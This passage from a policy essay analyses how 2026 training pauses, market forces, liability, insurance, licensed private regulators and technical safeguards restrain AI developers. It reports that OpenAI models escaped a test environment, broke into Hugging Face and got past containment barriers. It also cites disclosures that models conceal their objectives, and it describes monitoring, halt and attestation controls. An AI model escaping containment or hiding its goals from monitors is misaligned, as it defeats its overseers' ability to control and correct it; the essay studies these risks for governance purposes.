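Both could be right, since they measure different things. A six-week product delay might cost Anthropic a good deal of business while hardly changing when anyone builds a dangerous model. But if the lower figure is roughly correct, Anthropic gave up little ground in research, and the delay is weak evidence of whether it would accept a pause that put it well behind.

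The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept it up. Lifland's group estimates that keeping it up while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Research would continue during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. These forecasts depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up research, but even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait falls well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly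 reduce the risk.

Companies may be giving up more in less visible ways. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If that applied to all its work for a year, OpenAI would lose the equivalent of two months' computing, far more than it lost in September. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A company can reverse these decisions too, but it seems unlikely to move senior engineers off its next model purely for show.

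Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay. This is weak evidence against the idea that any pause would be commercially ruinous, because it covers only one morning's trading and other news may have contributed. OpenAI has said that its own pause hurt it competitively and that a developer holding back alone can fall behind its rivals, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI gives no figure there, and a company asking for rules that bind its rivals has a reason to emphasize the disadvantages of acting alone.

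Outsiders also have trouble confirming what Anthropic has stopped. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement on the forum LessWrong. One reader there asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks refining those models anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators roughly the same access as its staff, so they could answer the question better. They could also help with the next pause, because a rival is more likely to hold back if it can check that Anthropic is doing so.

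### Incidents, rivals or law?

Incidents explain OpenAI's pauses best. Both followed escapes by its own models, and in September the company stopped on the day of the escape. The two-company game is consistent with this. Suppose that a company that continues has a 25% chance of another breach, which would reduce its payoff by 5. The expected loss is 1.25, which is more than the penalty of 1 needed to make pausing the better choice. Once engineers repair the test environment and the chance falls to 10%, the expected loss is 0.5, and continuing is better again. This would explain why the September pause ended after eleven days. It also suggests a limit to such pauses, since the company counts only the harm it would bear itself. The chemical companies in Responsible Care likewise reduced their accidents but not their pollution.

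OpenAI's safety framework probably mattered too. The slowdown began on 7 August, before anyone had shown that Astra was critically dangerous, and it concerned a threshold the company had set for itself. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it. A voluntary norm seems to have changed the company's conduct, though only by a few weeks, and California had made such frameworks enforceable that January.

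Amodei says no incident or suspected incident prompted Anthropic's delay. That may be true of the decision itself, but in September he had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that two things convinced him the industry must slow down: the Hugging Face breach and how fast AI had begun to speed up AI research. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the breach had happened to it. Anthropic had also suspended non-essential training after escapes of its own, according to 北京商报.

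Rivals seem to have made the delay easier without causing it, since OpenAI had already paused twice. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, recounts that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's September proposal the day it appeared, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already opposed the idea. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that American companies also felt safer slowing down because Chinese developers were falling behind. If so, the companies behaved much like the leader in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, which takes more care as its lead grows, and their caution could disappear if the lead did.

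No statute required any of these pauses. The European Commission gained its power to fine frontier developers on 2 August, five days before OpenAI first slowed Astra, but OpenAI cited the breach and the model's abilities as its reasons. Government may still have influenced the companies' decisions. Parekh writes that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Both companies therefore had recent reason to think Washington could intervene without a law written for frontier AI.

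Anthropic also faced other pressures. Its delay came eleven days after its shares began trading, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters the day trading began, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each of these pressures influenced the decision, and a sincere wish for better security would have led to the same announcement.

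Anthropic will face a harder test in January. It has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment, and only Anthropic can judge whether it has met that standard. By January, OpenAI's own pause will have been over for three months, and Anthropic will have to decide whether to fall further behind by extending its delay.

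## Do markets and liability reward safer developers?

Anthropic could extend its delay more easily if caution earned it money. Customers might pay more for a careful company's models, investors might value it more highly, insurers might charge it less, and courts might make careless rivals pay for the harm they cause. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 showed outsiders these pressures in unusual detail, because securities law required the company to tell prospective shareholders what could go wrong.

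### What do business customers pay for?

A business that dislikes a model can buy another, which gives developers a strong reason to fix faults that customers notice. If a coding assistant keeps corrupting a bank's files, the bank will complain and eventually leave. The risk that someone could steal the model and use it to attack a hospital gives the bank much less reason to leave.

Suppose a developer is considering two precautions. More testing would stop its model from corrupting customers' files. Tighter security would spare customers some disruption, but would mostly protect other people from anyone who stole the model.

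| Precaution | Annual cost | Annual value to customers | Annual value to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| More testing | $10 million | $15 million | none |
| Tighter security | $10 million | $4 million | $50 million |

Customers would pay up to $15 million more for the tested model, so the developer can profit from testing. They would pay at most $4 million more for security, so the developer would lose at least $6 million by providing it, even though security does more than three times as much good as testing. Economists call the $50 million an externality, a cost or benefit to people outside the deal.

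It is hard to find a business that has publicly dropped a frontier developer because of a danger to other people. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 is an indirect test of whether customers leave for this reason. Revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, but Mowshowitz (2026) considers this poor growth for the company in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI because people disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, at the start of that quarter. If many businesses were inclined to leave a developer whose models had attacked a third party, OpenAI should have struggled instead. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic's own models had also got into other organisations' systems, and a worried customer had no obviously safer supplier.

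Mowshowitz also mentions problems over data retention with Anthropic's Fable model. Keeping records of how people use a model helps a developer catch misuse but can also expose a client's secrets, so customers may sometimes penalise this precaution.

Business customers protect themselves through contracts. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities. These are promises to cover someone else's losses without an upper limit, so they give the developer a strong reason to avoid faults that would lead to claims. But they are contract terms, so a hospital that never bought anything from Anthropic generally cannot rely on the indemnity in a bank's contract.

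### The Pentagon as a customer

A government has more reason than a bank to care about harm to outsiders, since many of those outsiders are its citizens. American federal agencies already expect cloud-computing suppliers to pass a security assessment, and they could demand something similar from companies that sell them AI.

In 2026 the US government used its buying power against a developer's restrictions. It had wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused because this would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that President Trump said in February he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

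Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and by late October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic lost a very large customer because it kept its restrictions, and this is one of the better examples of a company accepting a loss that no law imposed. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that other customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Still, a company with $16.8 billion of revenue in one quarter could afford to lose the government's business, while a smaller developer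 might have given in.

Officials can reasonably argue that an elected government, not its supplier, should decide which lawful uses of a model are acceptable. The restrictions concerned what the government did with Claude, so the dispute doesn't show that Washington would punish a developer for good security or careful testing. But other suppliers have now seen what can happen to a company that insists on limits. Anthropic's free-speech defence relies on the US Constitution, so even its freedom to turn down a customer without reprisal depends partly on law.

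### What did investors learn, and did they care?

Investors can restrain a company by selling its shares, refusing it new money or voting against its directors. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so it had a strong interest in keeping investors satisfied.

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus contains 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The length is partly legal self-protection, because shareholders can sue a company that leaves out an important risk but have a weaker case if it warned them. It is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous Anthropic is compared with other companies.

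Some of the disclosures are specific. Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Claude also writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. A company trying to sell shares has little commercial reason to volunteer this, although Anthropic has long talked openly about such dangers.

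The Securities Act of 1933 obliges companies to disclose material risks before selling shares to the public, so the warnings in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) are not evidence that investors had asked about safety. The Act is meant to protect people who buy shares, not people whom a model might harm. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus covering those risks.

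Investors have reason to worry about harm to the public when it is likely to cost the company money. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes treats rogue models as an operational risk that grows as AI agents become more autonomous, and says it can hurt shareholders through legal liability or tighter regulation. Both costs come from law, so investors would have less reason to object to a model that attacked strangers if courts and regulators did nothing about it.

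Shareholders can also see safety as a cost. Anthropic warns them that additional safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks the company played down the danger of its technology and its willingness to pay for safety. He also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but five weeks later it announced a delay to its next model. A company's statements to shareholders may therefore be a poor guide to how cautious it will be.

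The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised a public attack on Anthropic's reputation. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of warning about recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, while racing to build it first. It also says that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center separately accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

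More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart and Lawrence Lessig, who devised the four-part account of regulation. The founder of PauseAI, a campaign to halt AI development, signed alongside the founder of a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The signatories want different things from Anthropic, so an investor who took the statement seriously would not have known what to ask the company to change. But if the charge about branding is right, investors who pay more for a reputation for safety may be rewarding the reputation rather than the conduct, as happened with the chemical industry's Responsible Care initiative.

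*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows. This rise does not measure the statement's effect on the price, because new shares often rise on their first day, as banks tend to price them low, and Anthropic's might have risen further without the criticism. The shares rose again, by about 7%, on the day Anthropic announced its six-week delay. At most, these two days suggest that investors would tolerate both an attack on the company's safety record and a delay. Economists would normally compare the share's movements with those of the wider market around many such announcements, but Anthropic has been trading for only two weeks.

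Outside shareholders also have little voting power. Anthropic's founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company appoints a majority of the board. Shareholders therefore cannot easily replace managers for being too cautious or too reckless. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance profit against the interests of people its conduct affects. But it still has to attract investors. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, compared with the $131 billion it had on hand before the offering.

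### Insurers are excluding AI losses

An insurer can charge a careless developer more, require precautions as a condition of cover, or refuse to cover it. Sometimes an insurer wants more care than its customer does. LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the example of fireproofing a house, which also protects the neighbours. The owner has little reason to pay for that benefit, but a company that insures the whole street saves money on every house. An insurer would gain from a developer's security in the same way if it covered both the developer and many of the hospitals and banks that someone might attack with a stolen model.

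Many insurers have instead tried to avoid covering AI losses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April 2026 report in The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. Great American, Chubb and W. R. Berkley were among the companies that asked for exclusions, according to AllMind AI's *AI is too risky to insure*. Insurers say they could absorb a single loss of $400 million but not thousands of claims at once. That worry makes sense because a fault in a popular model could affect every business that uses it on the same day, whereas a fire in one city rarely coincides with fires in all the others.

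CSIS calls insurance the most important "de facto regulator" of AI deployment in the United States, one that currently regulates by withdrawing coverage. Withdrawal may make businesses slower to adopt AI, but it gives developers little reason to be careful, because a blanket exclusion applies equally to the safest and most dangerous models. It also removes the incentive in LawAI's example, since an insurer that has excluded AI losses from a hospital's policy saves nothing when a developer improves its security. The exclusions needed official approval, however, so the commissioners could have required something in return, such as continued coverage for any business whose AI supplier met a recognised security standard.

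Frontier developers can buy some insurance, though probably much less than they might need. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Sellers reports that insurance for Anthropic's directors and officers is becoming more expensive, and that the company's policies did not fully cover a $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had allegedly pirated.

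OpenAI has discussed setting up a "captive", an insurance company that it would own, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. OpenAI said at the time that it had insurance but no captive. A captive can help a company put money aside, but it gives no outside insurer a financial reason to inspect the company's safety.

The insurance market may improve. Semafor pointed out in October 2025 that insurers lost heavily on cyberattacks in the 2010s, when they had little history to go on, and then raised premiums, narrowed cover and built better models of the risk. To do the same for AI, insurers would need access to the AI models. Ed Pocock, writing for the insurance broker Gallagher, notes that Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of its reported ability to find and exploit software flaws. This was a sensible precaution, but it kept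 the model from some of the people insurers rely on to evaluate such models, which can make the risk harder to price.

Better data would not lead developers to insure fully against the largest disasters. A company worth $100 billion has no financial reason to buy $5 trillion of cover, because bankruptcy limits what its owners can lose. Insurers therefore never have to price the remaining $4.9 trillion, and the people who would suffer that loss have no say in the negotiation.

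### What would make a developer pay?

Liability law can turn harm to strangers into a cost for the company that caused it. In the earlier example, tighter security cost the developer $10 million a year and was worth $4 million to its customers and $50 million to everyone else. Suppose the $50 million is the expected saving from preventing a disaster that would cost other people $5 trillion, and tighter security lowers the chance of that disaster by 1 in 100,000 each year. If the developer expected to pay for the whole disaster, it would count the $50 million as its own saving and improve its security.

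But the developer's owners cannot lose more than the company is worth, and the victims might not win their case. The next table shows how much of the benefit the developer would count under different assumptions, with the $4 million from customers held constant.

| Value of the company | Chance that victims win | Annual benefit that the company counts | Worth $10 million to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
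| More than $5 trillion | Certain | $50 million + $4 million = $54 million | Yes |
| $1.5 trillion | Certain | $15 million + $4 million = $19 million | Yes |
| $1.5 trillion | One in three | $5 million + $4 million = $9 million | No |
| $100 billion | Certain | $1 million + $4 million = $5 million | No |

Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic's initial valuation was $1.5 trillion, so its owners have a lot to lose and liability could influence them considerably. It would influence a smaller developer with an equally dangerous model much less. Even in the table's second row, the company would refuse to spend $20 million on a precaution worth $54 million to everyone combined. The table omits one incentive for caution. After a disaster, customers might leave and governments might close the company, so its owners could lose everything even if the victims lost in court.

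Success in court is uncertain because judges have few cases or established tests for deciding what reasonable care a frontier developer owes to strangers. A little uncertainty can make a company more careful than necessary, since a little extra spending on care can help it avoid liability. Great uncertainty tends to make a company less careful, because extra care gives it very little protection if a jury might find it liable, or clear it, whatever it does. LawAI credits the common law with a "valiant attempt" to make frontier developers careful, but sees limits to what it can achieve.

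Anthropic's settlement with authors shows how much more liability can do when the law is specific. American copyright law lets a court award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully copies, without proof of how much the author lost. For 100,000 books, the maximum is $15 billion. Anthropic's lawyers warned of "potentially business-threatening statutory damages", and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion. No American statute sets similar damages for a model that escapes and damages a stranger's computers. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not let victims sue under them.

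Hiscott and Hendrycks report that lawsuits over loss of control have begun. These cases may gradually clarify what reasonable care means. The new state laws could help even without creating a right to sue. If most large developers publish frameworks that promise a certain test, a victim's lawyer can ask why the defendant didn't run it.

A legislature could also make developers strictly liable for some kinds of harm, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Victims would still have to show that the model caused the harm, and the company might be unable to pay. Courts could make developers pay for their risks while they still had money by awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents, based on how much worse each accident might have been. But American courts limit how far punitive damages can exceed the actual harm, and a judge would have to estimate the harm from a disaster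 that never happened.

### Private regulators under licence

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor and economist at Johns Hopkins University, proposes turning safety checks into a business that the government controls. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), she identifies two weaknesses in current efforts to govern AI. First, companies and industry bodies decide how much risk is acceptable, and the public has little say. Second, the science of measuring and reducing the risks is not settled, so governments cannot specify in detail what developers should do.

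Hadfield's solution, developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is "regulatory markets". The government would set an outcome, for instance that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to develop a biological weapon than existing tools do. It would then license several private regulators to work out which tests and safeguards achieve that outcome. Every developer would have to hire one and follow its requirements. The regulators would compete for clients, and the government would suspend or revoke the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcome.

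This would go further than the Illinois audits, which only check whether a developer has followed its own framework. A licensed regulator would set its own requirements and answer to the government for the results. Amodei's November essay similarly calls for mandatory testing by government agencies or "third-party organizations they license", as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

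Hadfield's closest precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American securities brokers. It can fine brokers or expel them from the market, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it and must approve its rules. FINRA supports the idea that a private body can regulate effectively under public supervision, though some critics think it has become too much like a government agency to bring the benefits of a private regulator. Because FINRA has no competitors, it provides little evidence about whether several such bodies should compete.

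The most obvious objection to competition between private regulators is that developers may choose the most lenient one. Hadfield accepts that regulators would want to attract developers, and sees some benefit in this because it would encourage them to find cheaper ways of achieving the same safety. She replies that a regulator that became too lenient would lose its licence and all its business, and that its rivals would have a reason to report it. She thinks private regulators would probably be no easier for industry to capture than public ones, and perhaps harder, because they could afford more expertise.

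That reply assumes that the government can tell when a regulator is failing, which is difficult when disasters are rare. Suppose a strict regulator keeps its clients' combined risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year, while a lenient one lets it rise to 1 in 100. Over five years, the strict regulator's clients would have a 99.5% chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and the lenient one's would have a 95% chance. The two regulators would probably have identical records despite the tenfold difference in annual risk. Officials would have to judge the regulators by the quality of their tests instead, which would require much of the technical knowledge that the scheme is meant to save officials from acquiring.

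Because there are so few frontier developers, a private regulator might depend on two large clients. It could lose half its income if one left, so it would find it hard to refuse either of them. Hadfield recognises that the scheme needs enough business in each field to support real competition, along with rules against conflicts of interest. Frontier AI may be too concentrated for this, but the scheme could suit AI hiring tools or medical software, where there are many more companies.

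Hadfield also proposes a national register of frontier models, with penalties for businesses that buy from an unregistered developer. Employers similarly face penalties if they don't check that a new recruit may legally work in the country. A bank with no reason to care about a hospital's safety would then have to check its supplier's registration, and the government could quickly stop sales of a dangerous model by suspending its registration. New York will require large developers to register from January 2027, but the duty falls on the developers, not their customers.

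Hadfield writes that the integrity of regulatory markets "rests entirely on the capacity of government" to supervise the private regulators. She thinks this should be easier than supervising AI developers directly, because the regulators would be fewer and would have to hand over whatever data the government demanded. Supervising them would still take a skilled public agency, and New York has only just begun to staff its AI oversight office.

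## Can technical safeguards bind the company that builds them?

Technical safeguards could reduce the number of skilled staff a public agency needs, because a filter or a locked-down network keeps working without anyone deciding each day to obey a rule. But many of the safeguards that people describe as limits on AI companies restrict the companies' customers or models instead.

### Whom does a safeguard restrain?

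The most familiar safeguards restrain users. In refusal training, a developer gives a model dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them, which adjusts its weights so that it tends to refuse. A misuse filter is separate software that checks the request, the answer or both, and blocks anything that looks like help with a biological weapon, for example. Because the filter runs separately on the developer's computers, it can work even when the model would have answered.

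A developer can contain a model by limiting the files and tools it may use, running its work on a simulated computer isolated from the real one, and cutting the whole cluster of machines off from the internet. It can also monitor what the model does within those limits. In the system OpenAI described in August 2026, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical boundary, the system pages staff.

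Restraining an AI company takes an outsider who can check what it does or withhold something it needs. Suppose a company promises a regulator that it runs its best model only with a monitor attached. With a technique called attestation, the computer's hardware takes a digital fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the company cannot read. The regulator checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version. If the company has removed the monitor, the fingerprints won't match. Attestation doesn't reveal what the company runs on its other machines, which is one reason people are interested in controls on chips.

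A developer can also encrypt a model's weights so that only approved software can decrypt them. If an outside body holds one of the keys, the company cannot run the model without that body's agreement. If the company holds every key, encryption protects the weights from theft but doesn't constrain the company. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists security for model weights in eleven companies' policies, but a company can secure its weights without giving anyone else a key.

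Finally, a third party can keep records. Google's cloud service sells access to Anthropic's Claude. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), it logs prompts and responses for some Claude models for 60 days, regardless of Anthropic's own policy. Anthropic cannot switch these logs off, but they cover only requests that go through Google and do not show how Anthropic trains Claude.

| Type of design | Example | Whom it mainly restrains | Who can remove it |
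|---|---|---|---|
| User safeguards | Refusal training, misuse filters | Customers | The developer |
| Containment and monitoring | Training without internet access | The model | The developer |
| Outside verification | Attestation, a key or log held by someone else | The developer | The outsider, or the developer if it can stop cooperating |

The last cell shows why even outside verification is not enough on its own. If a company stops sending signed fingerprints, the regulator can tell that something may be wrong, but somebody still has to be able to act on it.

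### Who holds the switch?

A developer can switch off the filters and containment it controls. On this argument, these safeguards show what the developer has decided to do, but they constrain it no more than its other decisions do unless a contract, an auditor or a law keeps them in place. Hashim made a similar complaint in April 2026 in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, writing that the public was at the mercy of a company "grading its own homework".

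OpenAI's own rules support the argument, because they give nobody outside the company a vote on safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

But the argument treats a company as one person. A safeguard that the chief executive can remove may still bind a researcher in a hurry, and people in a hurry make many dangerous decisions in a large company. OpenAI's measures of November 2026, for example, take some choices away from its researchers without constraining its leaders.

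### OpenAI's measures of November 2026

OpenAI strengthened its controls after its models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face in July. Its November document divides a model's life into three stages (research, use by staff and public release), with a safety review before a model moves to the next. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes the controls at each stage in detail, in Japanese.

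OpenAI's frontier models now train without live internet access during the research stage. The company announced this in October after a series of incidents (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). It also has its strongest models attack the containment, and acknowledges in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that they found ways past some of its barriers. The monitoring system automatically stops the job and calls security staff if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

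OpenAI's central Control Room system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The computers store their permission to run for a short time before checking it again, which causes the delay. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay. The halt acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a program. If the Control Room fails, frontier research models stop producing output.

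The 35-second figure covers only the time after the order to stop. When an agent in training reached an outside chatbot in September, the monitor raised the alarm quickly, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. A faster shutdown switch alone would have saved little of that time. The automatic halt probably matters more, because it doesn't wait for an engineer to decide whether the alarm is real.

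When OpenAI's staff start using a model for ordinary work, the ban on internet access ends, and the model can also reach the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and from then on relies more on the model's alignment and on monitoring. It also says that alignment alone cannot yet be trusted to prevent harm during research, so the review between research and ordinary use has a lot to establish.

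For such decisions, OpenAI has introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to proceed, as used in aviation and nuclear power. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching aviation's rigor would be hard because new abilities emerge unpredictably. By November, OpenAI had made safety cases part of its process. It says it will stop training or withhold a model if the evidence is insufficient, but it sets the standard and judges the evidence itself.

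These measures seem likely to restrain OpenAI's models and researchers more than its earlier measures did. How well they work is harder to judge from a company's own description, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring showed. The measures also don't stop OpenAI's leaders from reconnecting the training cluster next spring.

### Are some designs hard to undo?

Defenders of technical design can reply that companies rarely tear out something expensive that already works. There is something to this, but it depends on the kind of expense. Suppose a company has two safeguards:

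| | Cost to build | Annual running cost | Cost to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline training | $100 million | $5 million | $20 million |
| Monitoring | $10 million | $100 million | None |

Removing offline training would take four years to pay for itself, while switching off monitoring would save $100 million in the first year. The company can't recover the money it spent building either safeguard, so one that is expensive to build and cheap to run is much more secure against removal than one that is cheap to build and expensive to run.

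OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors, so the company has an ongoing reason to monitor less. Offline training may last longer because it took substantial engineering work to set up. Keeping training offline could still become a greater disadvantage if a rival's models learned faster with live internet access.

Some safeguards are built into the model itself. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether a developer could prevent a model from learning about biological threats by removing the relevant text from its training data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That was more than ten times the resistance of safeguards added after training.

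This is strong evidence that an outsider with limited resources would find the filtering hard to reverse in an existing model. It is weaker evidence that filtering constrains the developer, which still has the unfiltered data and can train its next model on it.

Designs can also persist because they spread as defaults. Ansari examined twenty ways to govern AI models while they are running and found that major providers already had the technical basis for fifteen in commercial use. Much of it exists for billing, preventing abuse and allocating computing capacity. A company is unlikely to remove the meter it uses to bill customers, and a regulator could build on that meter. But commercial defaults are a poor guide to precautions that mainly protect strangers, for the same reason that Responsible Care did better on accidents than on pollution. Defaults also vary between companies. The four providers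 in the study had built four different kinds of output filter, so a rule written for one might not fit another.

Law can make a design harder to drop even when it doesn't specify the design in detail. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company will keep using and revising its older Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. If OpenAI put the 35-second halt into the framework it publishes under SB 53, it could be fined for dropping the halt without openly revising that framework. A halt that appears only in a company's blog post is easier to abandon, although the Federal Trade Commission might object if the company kept advertising it.

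A large customer could also make the halt a condition of its contract. The auditors that OpenAI agreed to under the September accord could test the halt without warning and report the result to the board. OpenAI could also send an outside body a live, signed record of every halt order and override. Its leaders could still restart a model, but the outside body would be able to see that they had done so.

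### Twenty measures under four kinds of authority

Ansari's study gives the most systematic account of how far such measures depend on who is in charge. It rates each of the twenty measures in four settings. A measure is a "lever" if it is central to what those in charge can do, "supporting" if it adds protection, and "irrelevant" if it has no regulatory use for them. It is "blocked" if the setting lacks something the measure needs.

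| Who is in charge | Levers | Supporting | Irrelevant | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country's regulator | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Several governments, by agreement | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| AI companies regulating themselves | 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Cloud platforms that host models | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Self-regulation came out weakest because a voluntary agreement mostly records what its members already do and doesn't bind anyone who stays out. Ansari rates an off switch for a running model as supporting when companies regulate themselves, but rates the same switch as a lever when a national regulator is in charge, because the regulator can require companies to have one and order them to use it. This suggests that law and technical design are complements, although the ratings are judgements about what would work, not measurements of compliance.

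The three blocked measures are all ways of proving what a company ran. The first is attestation. The second is a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, which an outsider can check without seeing the model's weights. The third is a signed certificate, attached to each answer, that records the input, the model and the hardware set-up. All three need an independent body to verify the evidence or vouch for the keys. If the companies under scrutiny also write the standard and issue the certificates, an outsider has little more reason to trust a certificate than the companies' own public statements.

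Even with a trusted third party, not all three methods would be usable right away. The mathematical proofs work for small models but need far too much computing for frontier ones, and the certificates for each answer are still at the research stage. Ansari therefore rates both as irrelevant for a national regulator today. Attestation is closer to being usable because the technology already exists in commercial data centres. As of May 2026, however, none of the four providers offered it through the interface that customers use to run frontier models. Ansari attributes this to the providers' product decisions, which a regulator or a big customer might be able to change.

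Self-regulation did best on "chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning that outsiders can inspect the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A company can reveal this reasoning voluntarily. Providers also do so in such different ways that Ansari thinks they could agree on a common practice more easily than a legislature could write one. Later events partly fit this view. OpenAI wants the first shared safety check among developers to measure how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, though it has not proposed a pass mark.

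This measure gives little protection against a company that doesn't want to be watched. The company can hide the reasoning, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Ansari finds the measure adequate only against users with low or moderate resources.

The matrix is one person's judgement. A second rater checked a different set of ratings, which covered how ready the measures are for use, and agreed exactly on five of the seven measures checked, out of twenty in total. The blocked ratings also follow partly from Ansari's definition of self-regulation as companies acting without an independent certifier, which would exclude an industry group that paid for accredited auditors. It is unclear whether the definition would include the nuclear industry's institute, whose inspectors are on loan from other utilities.

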